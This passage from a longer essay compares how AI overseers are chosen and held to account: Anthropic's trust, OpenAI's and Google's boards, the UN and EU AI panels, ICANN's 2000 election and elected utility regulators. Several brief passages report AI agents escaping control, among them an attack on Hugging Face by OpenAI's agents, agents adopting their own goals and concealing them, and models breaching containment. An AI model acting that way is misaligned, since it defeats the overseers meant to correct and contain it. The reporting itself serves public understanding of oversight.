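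The trust also has a majority only when it fills its seats. It filled the last of its four in April 2026 by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned in May, which left the trust with three of the board's six directors and no majority. The trustees were responsible for filling his seat, but it was still empty at the end of October, at least five months later. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could usually break a tied vote, as loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The writer also urged the trust to get on with filling the seat.

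Even with all four directors in place, the trustees are several steps removed from any decision about a model. Under the share-offering documents, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees elect directors, directors oversee the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the staff who build and release Claude. It is unclear whether a disputed release would go to the board. Kevin Frazier, a law professor interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), had not seen any explicit requirement that it should. The trust has a right to advance notice of certain major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Some reports treat this as a power to block those steps, but on loops's reading, the trust would have to act through its directors to block them.

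The trustees do not have final control over the trust itself. In 2023 Anthropic expected them to agree most changes with the board or the stockholders, but it also included what it called failsafe provisions, which let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by the lawyers who worked on the design, defended it in similar terms. Under the 2026 arrangements, the founders can choose to end their special vote ten years after the listing, and it ends automatically once fewer than three of them remain. The trust would continue until 85% of the ordinary shareholders voted to end it, or until it gave up its role with the board's approval.

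### Who has served

Of the five people the board chose in 2023, only Shah was still a trustee in October 2026. Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank Center for a New American Security, had joined since then. Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court and the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, joined in January 2026, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July. In August Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Kahn (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, that the trust had since appointed Christopher Stubbs, who helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. One seat was still empty when Anthropic issued its final prospectus in November.

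At least nine people have therefore held the five seats in a little over three years. The newer trustees differ from the first group in one respect, their professional backgrounds, despite the common worry that co-opting members will pick people like themselves. The first trustees came mostly from charities and AI safety research, and some were in or close to the effective altruism movement. Shah, for example, had been a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator long close to the movement. The newer trustees come from central banking, the law, defence policy and physics.

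The trustees' professional backgrounds have hardly changed. Every trustee in office in October 2026 had run a well-known American institution or a large part of one: Bernanke the Federal Reserve, Fontaine a Washington think tank, Shah an international health organisation, and Stubbs the science division at Harvard. When Anthropic described its search in 2023, it mentioned finding suitable people and interviewing them, but not open applications. Someone like the hospital auditor who taught herself statistics at night would probably never hear of a vacancy, and the trustees would have to know of her already to consider her. The trust is therefore less open to outsiders than the imaginary safety board that read her application and turned her down.

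The qualities the board looked for add to the difficulty, because character is much harder to judge from a distance than technical knowledge. Strangers can check a candidate's knowledge through evidence such as published work, but to judge character, selectors tend to rely on their own acquaintance with the candidate or on the word of people they trust. Selecting for character by co-option therefore seems bound to select for connections too. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in picking the first trustees could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

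The trustees need to be competent mainly at choosing directors and judging their performance, though they also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions. Bernanke has run an institution through a financial crisis, and Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. Daniela Amodei praised him for following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field", which is a good quality in an overseer if he applies it to Anthropic.

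No current trustee has made a career in AI safety, although Anthropic's registration statement lists that field first among the trustees' areas of expertise. Christiano had such a career, but he is no longer a trustee. Mowshowitz writes that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. That need not matter if the trustees choose directors who can make up for it. In October, the directors they had chosen were Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who also worked in the first Trump White House. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. As a drug company's chief executive, Narasimhan knows a lot about testing dangerous products before selling them, perhaps more than most AI researchers. But if Anthropic's engineers told the committee that a model was safe,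 neither member would have the background to find a flaw in their evidence without help from staff or outside experts who did not report to management.

### Whether one-year terms help

Trustees serve one-year terms, so each needs renewal every year to stay, and a lazy or careless one can be replaced when the term ends. How accountable this makes them depends on who decides on renewal. Anthropic's 2023 statement provides for a vote of the trustees and mentions no way to dismiss one mid-term. A trustee who wants another year therefore presumably needs the support of the other three or four.

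Those colleagues are well placed to judge because, unlike outsiders, they see who reads the papers and who asks awkward questions. But they are also the people a dissenter annoys. Suppose most of the trustees want to keep a director who one trustee believes is too close to management. If that trustee keeps objecting, the others can let her term run out without accusing her of anything. The fixed terms that Yoshino and Lemos recommend would protect her, but they would also protect a trustee who had stopped doing the work.

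One-year terms make trustees more accountable to one another, but also more dependent on the majority. They do not make trustees directly dependent on Anthropic, which can comment on proposed trustees but has no vote. How well this protects the trust from company influence depends on the majority. Three trustees who were reluctant to cross the company could replace the other two within a year, as could three who were determined to resist it. Staggered five-year terms would slow either group down. One-year terms therefore reinforce whatever attitude already prevails on the trust, which makes the founders' and board's choice of the first five trustees even more important.

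No trustee is publicly known to have lost a seat in this way. The clearest sign of dependence so far is Cuéllar's move from overseeing Anthropic to working for it, about seven months after his appointment. Nothing suggests that he was lenient as a trustee, and his experience of law and diplomacy suits his new job. But any trustee can now see that a senior post at Anthropic is a possible next step, and the ban on a financial stake covers only what trustees own while they serve, not what they might earn afterwards. Because trustees have only a year's security, they may need another job soon. A rule that trustees may not work for the company for, say, three years after leaving would deal with this, though it would put off some good candidates. Legislatures and ancient Athens offer better evidence than this three-year-old trust on whether a cap on terms would also help.

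### Secrecy, and who can judge the trustees

Until October 2026 the public knew the trust mainly from Anthropic's own descriptions. Four days before Anthropic filed for its listing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque because it had great influence under undisclosed rules. Earlier that month, loops had complained that outsiders could not rule out further conditions on how trustees were chosen, or an agreement binding the trust to appoint particular directors. loops argued that humanity has an interest in knowing who governs Anthropic, since the company's stated purpose is to benefit humanity.

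Anthropic has now answered much of this criticism by publishing the trust agreement and the founders' agreement, which were among the 33 exhibits in its filing of 26 October (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). But it had run the trust for three years without publishing them, and did so when it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that stayed private might never publish such agreements.

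Published rules set out what trustees may do but don't require them to explain what they did. The closest thing to a regular explanation is the trust's two-page commentary at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), an annual account of the company's progress towards its mission. By Bovens's definition, the commentary provides information but does not yet amount to accountability.

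The people who can impose consequences on the trustees are mostly investors. The lawyers who helped design the trust wrote that its terms could be enforced by the company itself or by groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough. An 85% supermajority of shareholders can also end the trust. Fortune (2026) described a paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but singled out this power of termination. The power is awkward because it makes the trustees ultimately answerable to the group from which the trust is supposed to insulate the company. The high threshold makes termination unlikely, which protects the trustees both from investors who want more profit and from investors who think the trustees have neglected their duties.

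The public can't do any of this, and co-option makes that hard to fix because trustees have no outside selector to report to. Anthropic could narrow the gap without giving up the trust's independence from investors. For example, the trustees could publish their reasons for each appointment and renewal, and answer questions from a legislative committee once a year. The committee would have no vote on who served, but the public would at least see when a trustee could not explain an appointment.

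### OpenAI's board and Google's council

OpenAI's experience shows that a board's formal powers can have little effect in practice. The directors of its controlling nonprofit had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The staff revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker notes that a later independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety.

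OpenAI's selection of directors had worked in one sense, because they were independent enough to dismiss a popular chief executive, which many boards would not do. But they lacked the support of the people whose cooperation they needed, and no clause in a charter could provide it. Different directors might have explained themselves better or won over senior staff beforehand, so the choice of directors may also have mattered. Still, an equally determined board with the same poor standing among employees would probably have failed too. Anthropic's rule on the designated director gives employees a formal vote in one kind of dispute, while OpenAI's employees got their way by threatening to leave.

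The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, still chooses the commercial company's directors. It has no shareholders to elect its own board, so the board fills its own vacancies, which is again co-option. Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, joined the board in September 2026, so the same small pool of people supplies overseers to competing companies. The Safety and Security Committee's members also come from this board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for the many foundation directors who also sit on the company's board "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

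OpenAI's committee has a more direct power than Anthropic's trustees because it can halt a release. Normally, though, a group of OpenAI staff assesses a model's risks, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough. To block an approved release, the committee's members must be willing to confront a chief executive who has already survived one attempt by a board to remove him.

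Google's external council on AI ethics ended in a dispute over its members. Google announced the eight-person council in late March 2019. It could advise the company but could not stop a product or appoint anyone. Google chose the members, who included academics, a former diplomat, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against James because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. One member withdrew, and Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it, before it had given any advice.

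Google's defenders could fairly say that a council on ethics should include conservatives because many people share their views. The protesters could reply that someone who opposed legal protections for transgender people was a poor choice to advise on how AI might harm them. The two sides disagreed about what counts as good moral judgement, and Google had no procedure for settling the question that either side had reason to accept. It had picked the members itself, so every objection to a member was an objection to Google. A body that can give orders may survive such a dispute, because people have to deal with it whatever they think of its members. An advisory council can rely only on its reputation, which Google's council lost before its first meeting.

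## The UN and EU scientific panels on AI: open applications and political appointment

The United Nations and the European Union also chose experts on merit, but more publicly than Google did. Each invited anyone to apply for a seat on a scientific panel on AI and had officials screen the applications. Political bodies then made the appointments. The General Assembly, where every UN member state has a vote, appointed the UN panel, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed the EU panel.

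### The UN panel's rules

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity rather than as representatives of a government or employer. The UN General Assembly set the rules for choosing them in a resolution in August 2025. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had to publish selection criteria, hold an open call and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. Candidates needed "outstanding expertise" in AI and related fields. Guterres also had to balance the list by region and gender, and to consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. Governments could nominate candidates, and their nominations were to receive "due consideration", but the resolution did not require applicants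 to have their government's backing.

Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. These interests do not disqualify anyone, so an employee of an AI company can serve if she discloses her job. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, published at Oxford, would have kept people with direct ties to industry or government off the main committee, but allowed each working group up to three experts with industry ties. The resolution has no procedure for removing a member and no rule on whether members may serve again.

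Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the UN panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that the bloc wanted more involvement in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides agreed more readily that the panel should be independent of big technology companies.

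### One list and one vote

Guterres reported more than 2,600 candidates in the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the education and science agency UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. With 40 seats to fill, the average candidate had about a 1.5% chance of selection. At most two Americans could get seats however many applied, so an American probably had a much lower chance than someone from a country with few AI researchers.

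Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026, according to UN News' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026), and the Assembly voted on it eight days later. At the same meeting, the Assembly filled two seats on a UN inspection body without a vote, but the United States requested a recorded vote on the panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states recorded no position.

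The United States objected to the panel itself rather than to any of its members, two of whom are American. Its representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also warned against attempts to "regulate or stifle" new technologies, though the panel has no power to regulate.

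Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, Andrei Neznamov, the only Russian member. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned bank, and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Ukraine's representative saw a potential conflict of interest in such links. Because the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, Ukraine could not withhold its support from Neznamov alone.

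### What the UN panel has published

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first full report is due in 2027. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas the preliminary report covers, including the science of AI, its economic effects, human rights and child safety. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. UN News (2026) reported that Guterres welcomed the report and told governments "do not wait".

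In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticized the panel for publishing no declarations of its members' interests, although every candidate had to supply one. The report named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much they gave or on what conditions. It also did not describe members' disagreements, stating only that no member endorsed every point. The critics did not oppose having a panel, since Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating one.

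They also thought the report gave too much space to the most advanced models and to catastrophic risk, and too little to the harm existing systems do. They noticed that these priorities matched the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They did not doubt those members' integrity, but they wanted to know how the panel had ranked its topics. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that month makes the emphasis on loss of control look more reasonable, but how the panel ranked its topics is still unclear. This matters for selection because whoever picks the 40 experts also has some influence over which dangers governments hear about.

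Complaints about money continued in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

That month the panel also published a brief on the Hugging Face incident. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present together in a real system. It warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do, and that stopping this incident did not guarantee stopping the next. The panel produced the brief in about two months, whereas the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, takes six or seven years for each assessment. The drawback of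 this speed, as Oweke points out, is that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

### How the EU chose its panel

The EU's scientific panel has a narrower job. It helps the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act, supervise general-purpose models such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows up to 60 members, who serve two-year terms that the Commission can renew any number of times.

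The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required applicants to have a PhD "or equivalent experience" and "proven scientific impact". It also required them to show expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as testing what models can do, protecting them from theft, or measuring the computing power used to train them. Qualified applicants who were not selected went on a reserve list, from which the Commission can replace a member who leaves.

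At least four-fifths of the EU panel's members must come from EU countries or from Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Each of these countries gets at least one seat if it has a suitable applicant, and none gets more than three. The rule on gender is weaker. The Commission aims for balance as far as possible and prefers the underrepresented gender when choosing between two equally qualified candidates, which helps only if selectors are willing to rate two candidates as equal.

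The EU is stricter than the UN about ties to industry. Members of the EU panel may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. Four members of the UN panel work at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, and they would have to leave those jobs to join the EU panel. Past employment is allowed, and EU panel member Miles Brundage used to work at OpenAI. The declaration form asks about the previous five years, so the public can at least see such links.

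The European Commission announced the 60 members of the EU panel on 1 June 2026. They include someone from each of the EU's 27 countries, and most work at universities. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher at Cambridge, as their chair. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, is also a member.

### The power to raise an alert

Under *Article 90* of the AI Act, the EU panel can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

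At least 31 of the 60 members must vote for an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, such as demanding documents or testing the model, and it may close the alert without acting. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company, if a third of its members agree. The AI Office must give the panel reasons if it refuses such a request, but the regulation does not require reasons for closing an alert.

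*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025, a year before it gained its full powers of investigation. The Commission did not appoint the panel until ten months into that period, so nobody could send an alert for most of it.

Nobody has publicly reported a qualified alert since then either, but the panel has had some influence informally. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting about AI agents escaping human control, and afterwards its members suggested questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed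 as a result. The AI Office was already looking into the incidents by then, so an alert would have added little. Alerts would be more useful for dangers that the experts notice before the officials do.

### Who gets in

The open calls considerably widened access by country, but the balance rules probably did more. A researcher in Kampala can apply to the UN panel without knowing anyone in New York, whereas an outsider has no obvious way to seek a seat on Anthropic's trust. The UN panel's members come from 37 countries, including Burkina Faso, Uganda and Saint Kitts and Nevis, and about half of them are women. Without the balance rules, UN officials could have read 2,600 applications and still picked 40 professors from a few rich countries. In the EU, 49 of the 60 members come from the countries with guaranteed seats, only one more than the minimum, which suggests that the Commission might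 otherwise have chosen more people from elsewhere.

Access widened much less for people without academic careers. According to the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, at least 35 of the 40 members have a doctorate or some kind of university chair or lectureship. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, is also a professor at Columbia University. The hospital auditor who taught herself statistics could have applied to either panel. The EU would have rejected her for lack of scientific impact. The UN's rules did not require a degree, but she would have competed with people who could list publications and prizes.

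The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* describes panel membership as unpaid. A professor can usually do such work while her university keeps paying her, but someone who loses a day's wages for each meeting may not be able to afford it. The EU refunds its panel members' travel but pays them only for specific tasks that the AI Office requests.

The UN's call was open, but officials at home also screened some applicants. In Algeria, the University of Jijel circulated instructions that allowed seven applications from each regional conference of universities and ten from a national research directorate. The higher education ministry had to approve these before the candidates applied online. The University of Setif's *Call for Applications* mentions the same "national validation step". An Algerian academic could perhaps have applied directly, but few people want to defy the ministry that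 runs their university.

Nationality is also only a rough guide to background. At least six of the UN panel's members from developing countries have posts at universities in Europe or North America, including the Senegalese member at Princeton and the Egyptian member at ETH Zurich. Princeton and ETH Zurich each have two people on the panel, the most that the affiliation limit allows. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, counted four of its own among the panel's 40 members, and the University of Cambridge names five current or former members of a single research centre on the EU panel, including its chair. Someone who has moved abroad may still know her home country well. The member from Burkina Faso, for example, teaches in Luxembourg but co-founded an AI centre at a university in Ouagadougou. Even so, the UN panel's members from poor countries seem usually to have had academic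 careers that few people in those countries can have.

On the whole, the open calls attracted more people with credentials, from more countries. Many of the 2,600 UN applicants must have been able to do the work, and the UN could have chosen by lottery among those who passed the screening.

### Can these panels do the work?

The EU chose panel members whose expertise closely matches their task. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. The panel's 60 outside specialists in model testing, cyber-attacks and biological weapons are therefore a considerable addition. However, they work part-time, and the AI Office decides which company information they see.

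The UN panel has a wider range of expertise, including an expert on children's rights online as well as computer scientists. Its main weakness so far has been its methods. The panel's founding resolution did not settle how it should weigh evidence or handle disagreement, and Oweke notes that the 40 members, most of them new to UN politics, had to work this out themselves while meeting mainly online. At the February vote, Britain's representative had urged them to agree on such procedures and publish them. A rulebook and more staff might have solved this problem, but choosing even better scientists would not have.

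### What a vote of governments adds

Expertise alone does not give the panel's members authority, and the Assembly's vote supplies only part of what is missing. Many of the UN's member governments are not democratic, and a vote by a government that jails its critics reveals little about what its citizens would accept. Even in democracies, very few people can have known about the vote. The vote does show that most governments were willing to work with this panel, which is useful for a body that advises governments.

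Voting on the whole list makes the authorisation even weaker, because the result is not evidence that 117 governments thought Neznamov, or any other particular candidate, was suitable. Separate votes on each name would probably be worse. A group of governments could reject a scientist who had criticised them, and ambitious candidates would learn to avoid such criticism years in advance. A better remedy would be to publish every candidate's declaration of interests with the list and let governments raise objections that the Secretary-General must answer before the vote, although this would take longer than eight days.

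The EU panel has a better claim to democratic legitimacy. The elected European Parliament and ministers from elected governments passed the AI Act, which created the panel, and they can amend it. The Commission, which appoints the experts, needs Parliament's approval to take office, and Parliament can force it to resign by censuring it. Few voters follow any of this, but those who dislike how the panel works can complain to their elected representatives and eventually vote against them.

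Both panels also need less authority than a body that gives orders, but advice can still have large effects. Governments may spend less on preventing discrimination by the AI systems that employers already use if the UN panel tells them for three years that loss of control is the most urgent danger, and nobody will have voted for that choice. In the EU, an official who closed an alert from the experts shortly before a disaster would have to defend that decision, which gives the experts more influence than the rules suggest. Still, the vote of 12 February was not a mandate for anything stronger than advice. If governments wanted the UN panel to decide which models are safe to release, they would need to give it that power by treaty and choose its members again.

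### Who can call the experts to account

The General Assembly can question the UN panel's co-chairs up to twice a year, which makes it a forum in Bovens's sense. The consequences members could face are less clear, because the Assembly has no set way to dismiss someone who hides a conflict of interest or never attends. It can reconsider the panel's whole mandate at a review in its 2027–28 session, but ending the panel would be out of proportion to one member's failings.

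The Commission can dismiss an EU panel member who takes a job with an AI provider, leaks confidential information or stops contributing, and it decides every two years whom to renew. The regulation does not list an unwelcome opinion among the grounds for dismissal, but the Commission needs no grounds to refuse renewal. If the panel warns about a model and the AI Office closes the alert, a member who publicly criticises that decision risks not being renewed.

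## Electing technical overseers: the ICANN vote of 2000 and American utility commissioners

Elected overseers would depend on the public rather than officials for another term, but as of December 2026 voters do not appear to have elected the members of any body set up specifically to oversee advanced AI. Elected politicians do oversee AI, but voters judge them on taxes, schools and much else, so they can neglect AI and still win. The closest precedents for directly electing technical overseers come from ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and addresses, and from American states that elect their electricity regulators.

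### How ICANN ran a worldwide election

ICANN, a nonprofit corporation in California, began taking over this coordination from the US government in 1998. Its decisions affect people in every country, and some are less technical than they look. For instance, deciding who may run a new web address ending, similar to .com, raises questions about trademarks and competition.

The plan for ICANN reserved nine of the 19 board seats for directors representing ordinary internet users. The board at first wanted users to elect a council that would pick these directors. After campaigners objected at a meeting in Cairo in March 2000, it agreed to let users elect five directors themselves. The fullest account of the vote is the *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections* by the Carter Center, which monitors elections around the world. The report's author had sat on the committee that designed the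 ICANN election, so he was not a fully independent observer.

Under ICANN's *Rules for 2000 At Large Director Selection Process* (2000), anyone aged 16 or over with an email address and a postal address could join the electorate for free. Applicants registered online, received a PIN by post, and then returned to the website to activate their membership. They could then vote online during the first ten days of October. The letter was meant to stop people registering twice, but someone with several email addresses could get round it fairly easily.

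A board-appointed committee nominated some candidates. To get on the ballot, anyone else needed endorsements from 2% of the members in their region, with a minimum of 20, and from at least two countries. Each region could have up to seven candidates. The designers considered making candidates take a technical quiz but decided to trust the voters' judgement.

ICANN divided the world into five regions, each of which elected one director. This guaranteed seats to places with few internet users, and CBS News (2000) reported that it was also meant to limit American influence. Voters ranked the candidates, and if nobody had a majority, the lowest-placed candidate dropped out and that candidate's votes passed to the voters' next choices. In every region except North America, the winner had a majority on the first count.

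ICANN had expected at most about 20,000 people to register. About 158,000 did, and in the last days so many people tried to register that the server failed and an unknown number gave up. Only 76,183 activated their membership, and 34,035 voted. The membership figures below come from ICANN's *Final Total of Activated At Large Members* (2000), and the vote counts come from the Carter Center.

| Region | Activated members | Votes | Winner |
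|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 315 | 130 | Nii Quaynor (Ghana) |
| Asia and Pacific | 38,246 | 17,745 | Masanobu Katoh (Japan) |
| Europe | 23,442 | 11,309 | Andy Müller-Maguhn (Germany) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3,548 | 1,402 | Ivan Moura Campos (Brazil) |
| North America | 10,632 | 3,449 | Karl Auerbach (United States) |

An African vote therefore counted for about 136 times as much as an Asian one. There was a case for this imbalance, since a single worldwide ballot would probably have left Africa with no elected director. Many countries make a similar compromise by giving small regions extra weight in one chamber of parliament. The designers expected a later worldwide vote for the other four user seats to restore the balance, but ICANN never held one.

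### How national campaigns shaped the vote

The electorate was whoever signed up, so the result depended heavily on who was organising. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study's *ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice* (2001) describes what happened in Asia. In May 2000, ICANN published registrations by country, and Japan had only 338. Japanese businesses and officials feared that their country would lose its only director. With strong support from the telecommunications ministry, industry groups set up a forum to get people to register. Many companies emailed their employees asking them to register and later told them whom to vote for. The most effective advertisement was probably a banner on Yahoo! Japan linking to the forum's website. By the end of July, 38,931 people in Japan had registered.

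China reacted to Japan's lead, and its registrations rose from 71 to 28,732 in one week in July, apparently helped by a prize draw in which new members could win a computer. Many of these people never became voters. Some had probably lost interest, and others may never have received their PINs, since about 10,000 letters came back as undeliverable. ICANN had addressed its letters in the Latin alphabet, which probably made delivery in China harder.

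Katoh, the candidate whom Japan's government and several large companies supported, won 78% of the vote in Asia and the Pacific. The campaign also helped keep rivals off the ballot, because the region had so many members that a candidate needed 768 endorsements to stand without the committee's nomination. Kuo-Wei Wu of Taiwan got 765. Japanese civil society groups complained that companies and the ministry had organised the vote from above. The organisers replied, correctly, that the rules did not forbid this. Until shortly before then, Japanese employers had also commonly told their workers how to vote in ordinary elections.

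Germany had a similar surge with less help from the state. The news site Spiegel Online campaigned for people to take part, and 20,475 people in Germany registered, compared with 2,150 in the United Kingdom. Three of Europe's seven candidates were German.

National mobilisation was only part of the election, however. Müller-Maguhn was the spokesman of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, and Auerbach was an engineer and a persistent critic of ICANN. Both got on the ballot through members' endorsements rather than the board's committee. An election can seat people whom a board's existing members would never have picked, and such people may be useful overseers. When ICANN's management restricted Auerbach's access to its corporate records, he sued, and in 2002 a California court ruled that a director was entitled to see them.

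### Why ICANN gave up on elections

In February 2002, ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, proposed abolishing the elections. In ICANN's *President's Report* (2002), he called the idea of letting a self-selected pool of unknown voters choose directors "not just flawed, but fatally flawed". There was no world electoral roll and no consistent way to verify voters' identities, so an organised group could capture the vote. Voters might also choose for reasons unrelated to the internet's stability. ICANN was short of money and staff, and Lynn thought it had spent three years arguing about representation instead of doing its job. He argued that governments, for all their faults, had a better claim to represent the public than a few thousand volunteers.

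Lynn was right about the electoral roll. The Carter Center accepted the election as valid but admitted that nobody could vouch for the list of voters and that everyone had relied on good faith. The turnout is also hard to defend as a mandate, since 34,035 people voted on behalf of several hundred million internet users.

Under his replacement plan, governments would nominate five directors and a nominating committee would propose five more, with the board confirming all ten. The problem was that the board would also have appointed most of the committee, and three of its own members would have sat on it. This came close to co-option, which is how Anthropic's trustees choose their successors. According to Mondaq's *ICANN committee refines governance reform proposal*, a reform committee dropped the seats for governments but kept the nominating committee, which would choose five to seven directors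 to represent the whole internet community. ICANN's *Evolution and Reform* (2002) records that the board adopted the reform plan in June 2002.

Palfrey (2004) found in *The End of the Experiment* that almost all the public comments ICANN received opposed the change. Palfrey, a law scholar, reviewed about 100,000 messages to ICANN and looked closely at four decisions. The board's decisions had no consistent relation to public opinion, and advice from technical reviewers and ICANN's own specialist bodies seemed to matter more. Palfrey acknowledged that the board may have been right each time, but he thought it lost legitimacy by inviting the public's views and then appearing to ignore them.

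The elected directors' terms ended in December 2002 without another vote. This is the most serious gap in the ICANN record, because voters hold officials to account mainly by judging their record when they seek re-election. ICANN's members never got that chance, so the experiment provides a good deal of evidence about who wins a global election but almost none about whether such an election keeps overseers honest.

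Facebook tried something simpler between 2009 and 2012, when it let users vote on its policies, though not on who would run the company. The result was binding only if more than 30% of active users voted. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009), about 0.32% of some 200 million users had voted shortly before the polls closed in 2009, and Facebook waived the threshold. About three quarters of those voters had chosen the policy that Facebook wanted. The Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* records that in June 2012, 87% of 342,632 voters wanted to keep the existing policies, but Facebook adopted its new ones anyway because turnout was too low. The last vote, that December, was partly on whether to abolish such votes. Schrage (2012), in *Our Site Governance Vote*, reported that 589,141 of the 668,872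 voters opposed the changes. A binding result would have required around 300 million voters, so Facebook was free to end the system. An AI company that promised its users a vote on the same terms would give up very little.

### Elected and appointed regulators

American utility commissioners set electricity prices, which nearly everyone notices on their bills, whereas most people in 2000 had never heard of ICANN. In most states the governor or legislature appoints the commissioners, but in about ten the public elects them. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*, asked whether the method of selection affects what customers pay.

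In their theory, a voter has only one vote for governor, so if she cares more about schools or crime, she is unlikely to switch parties over electricity prices, even if she dislikes the governor's choice of regulators. Electricity companies care a great deal about those prices and can reward a governor who appoints sympathetic regulators. A governor can therefore please the industry without losing many votes. If the public elects the regulator separately, electricity is almost the only issue in the race, and candidates do better by promising to protect consumers.

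To test this, Besley and Coate compared electricity prices over several decades in 40 states that had kept the same method of selection throughout. They analysed prices separately for households, for shops and offices, and for factories, and concluded that states with elected regulators favoured consumers more. Besley has also cited similar evidence that telephone rates in 1985 were lower in states that elected their commissioners, and that the market value of life insurers doing business in California fell sharply after the state began to elect its insurance commissioner.

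Other studies make the picture less clear. Primeaux and Mann (1986) found no statistically significant difference in electricity prices between states that elect commissioners and states that appoint them. Several studies from the early 2000s found that telephone companies charged rivals more to lease parts of their networks in states with elected commissioners. High lease charges protect the established company from competition, which may hurt customers in the long run. One possible explanation for the higher charges is that voters see their own phone bills but not what companies charge each other.

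Low prices are also an imperfect measure of good regulation. A commissioner can keep bills down for years by refusing to let a company recover the cost of replacing old power lines. Customers will be grateful until the lines fail, and the commissioner may have retired by then.

### Why comparing states can mislead

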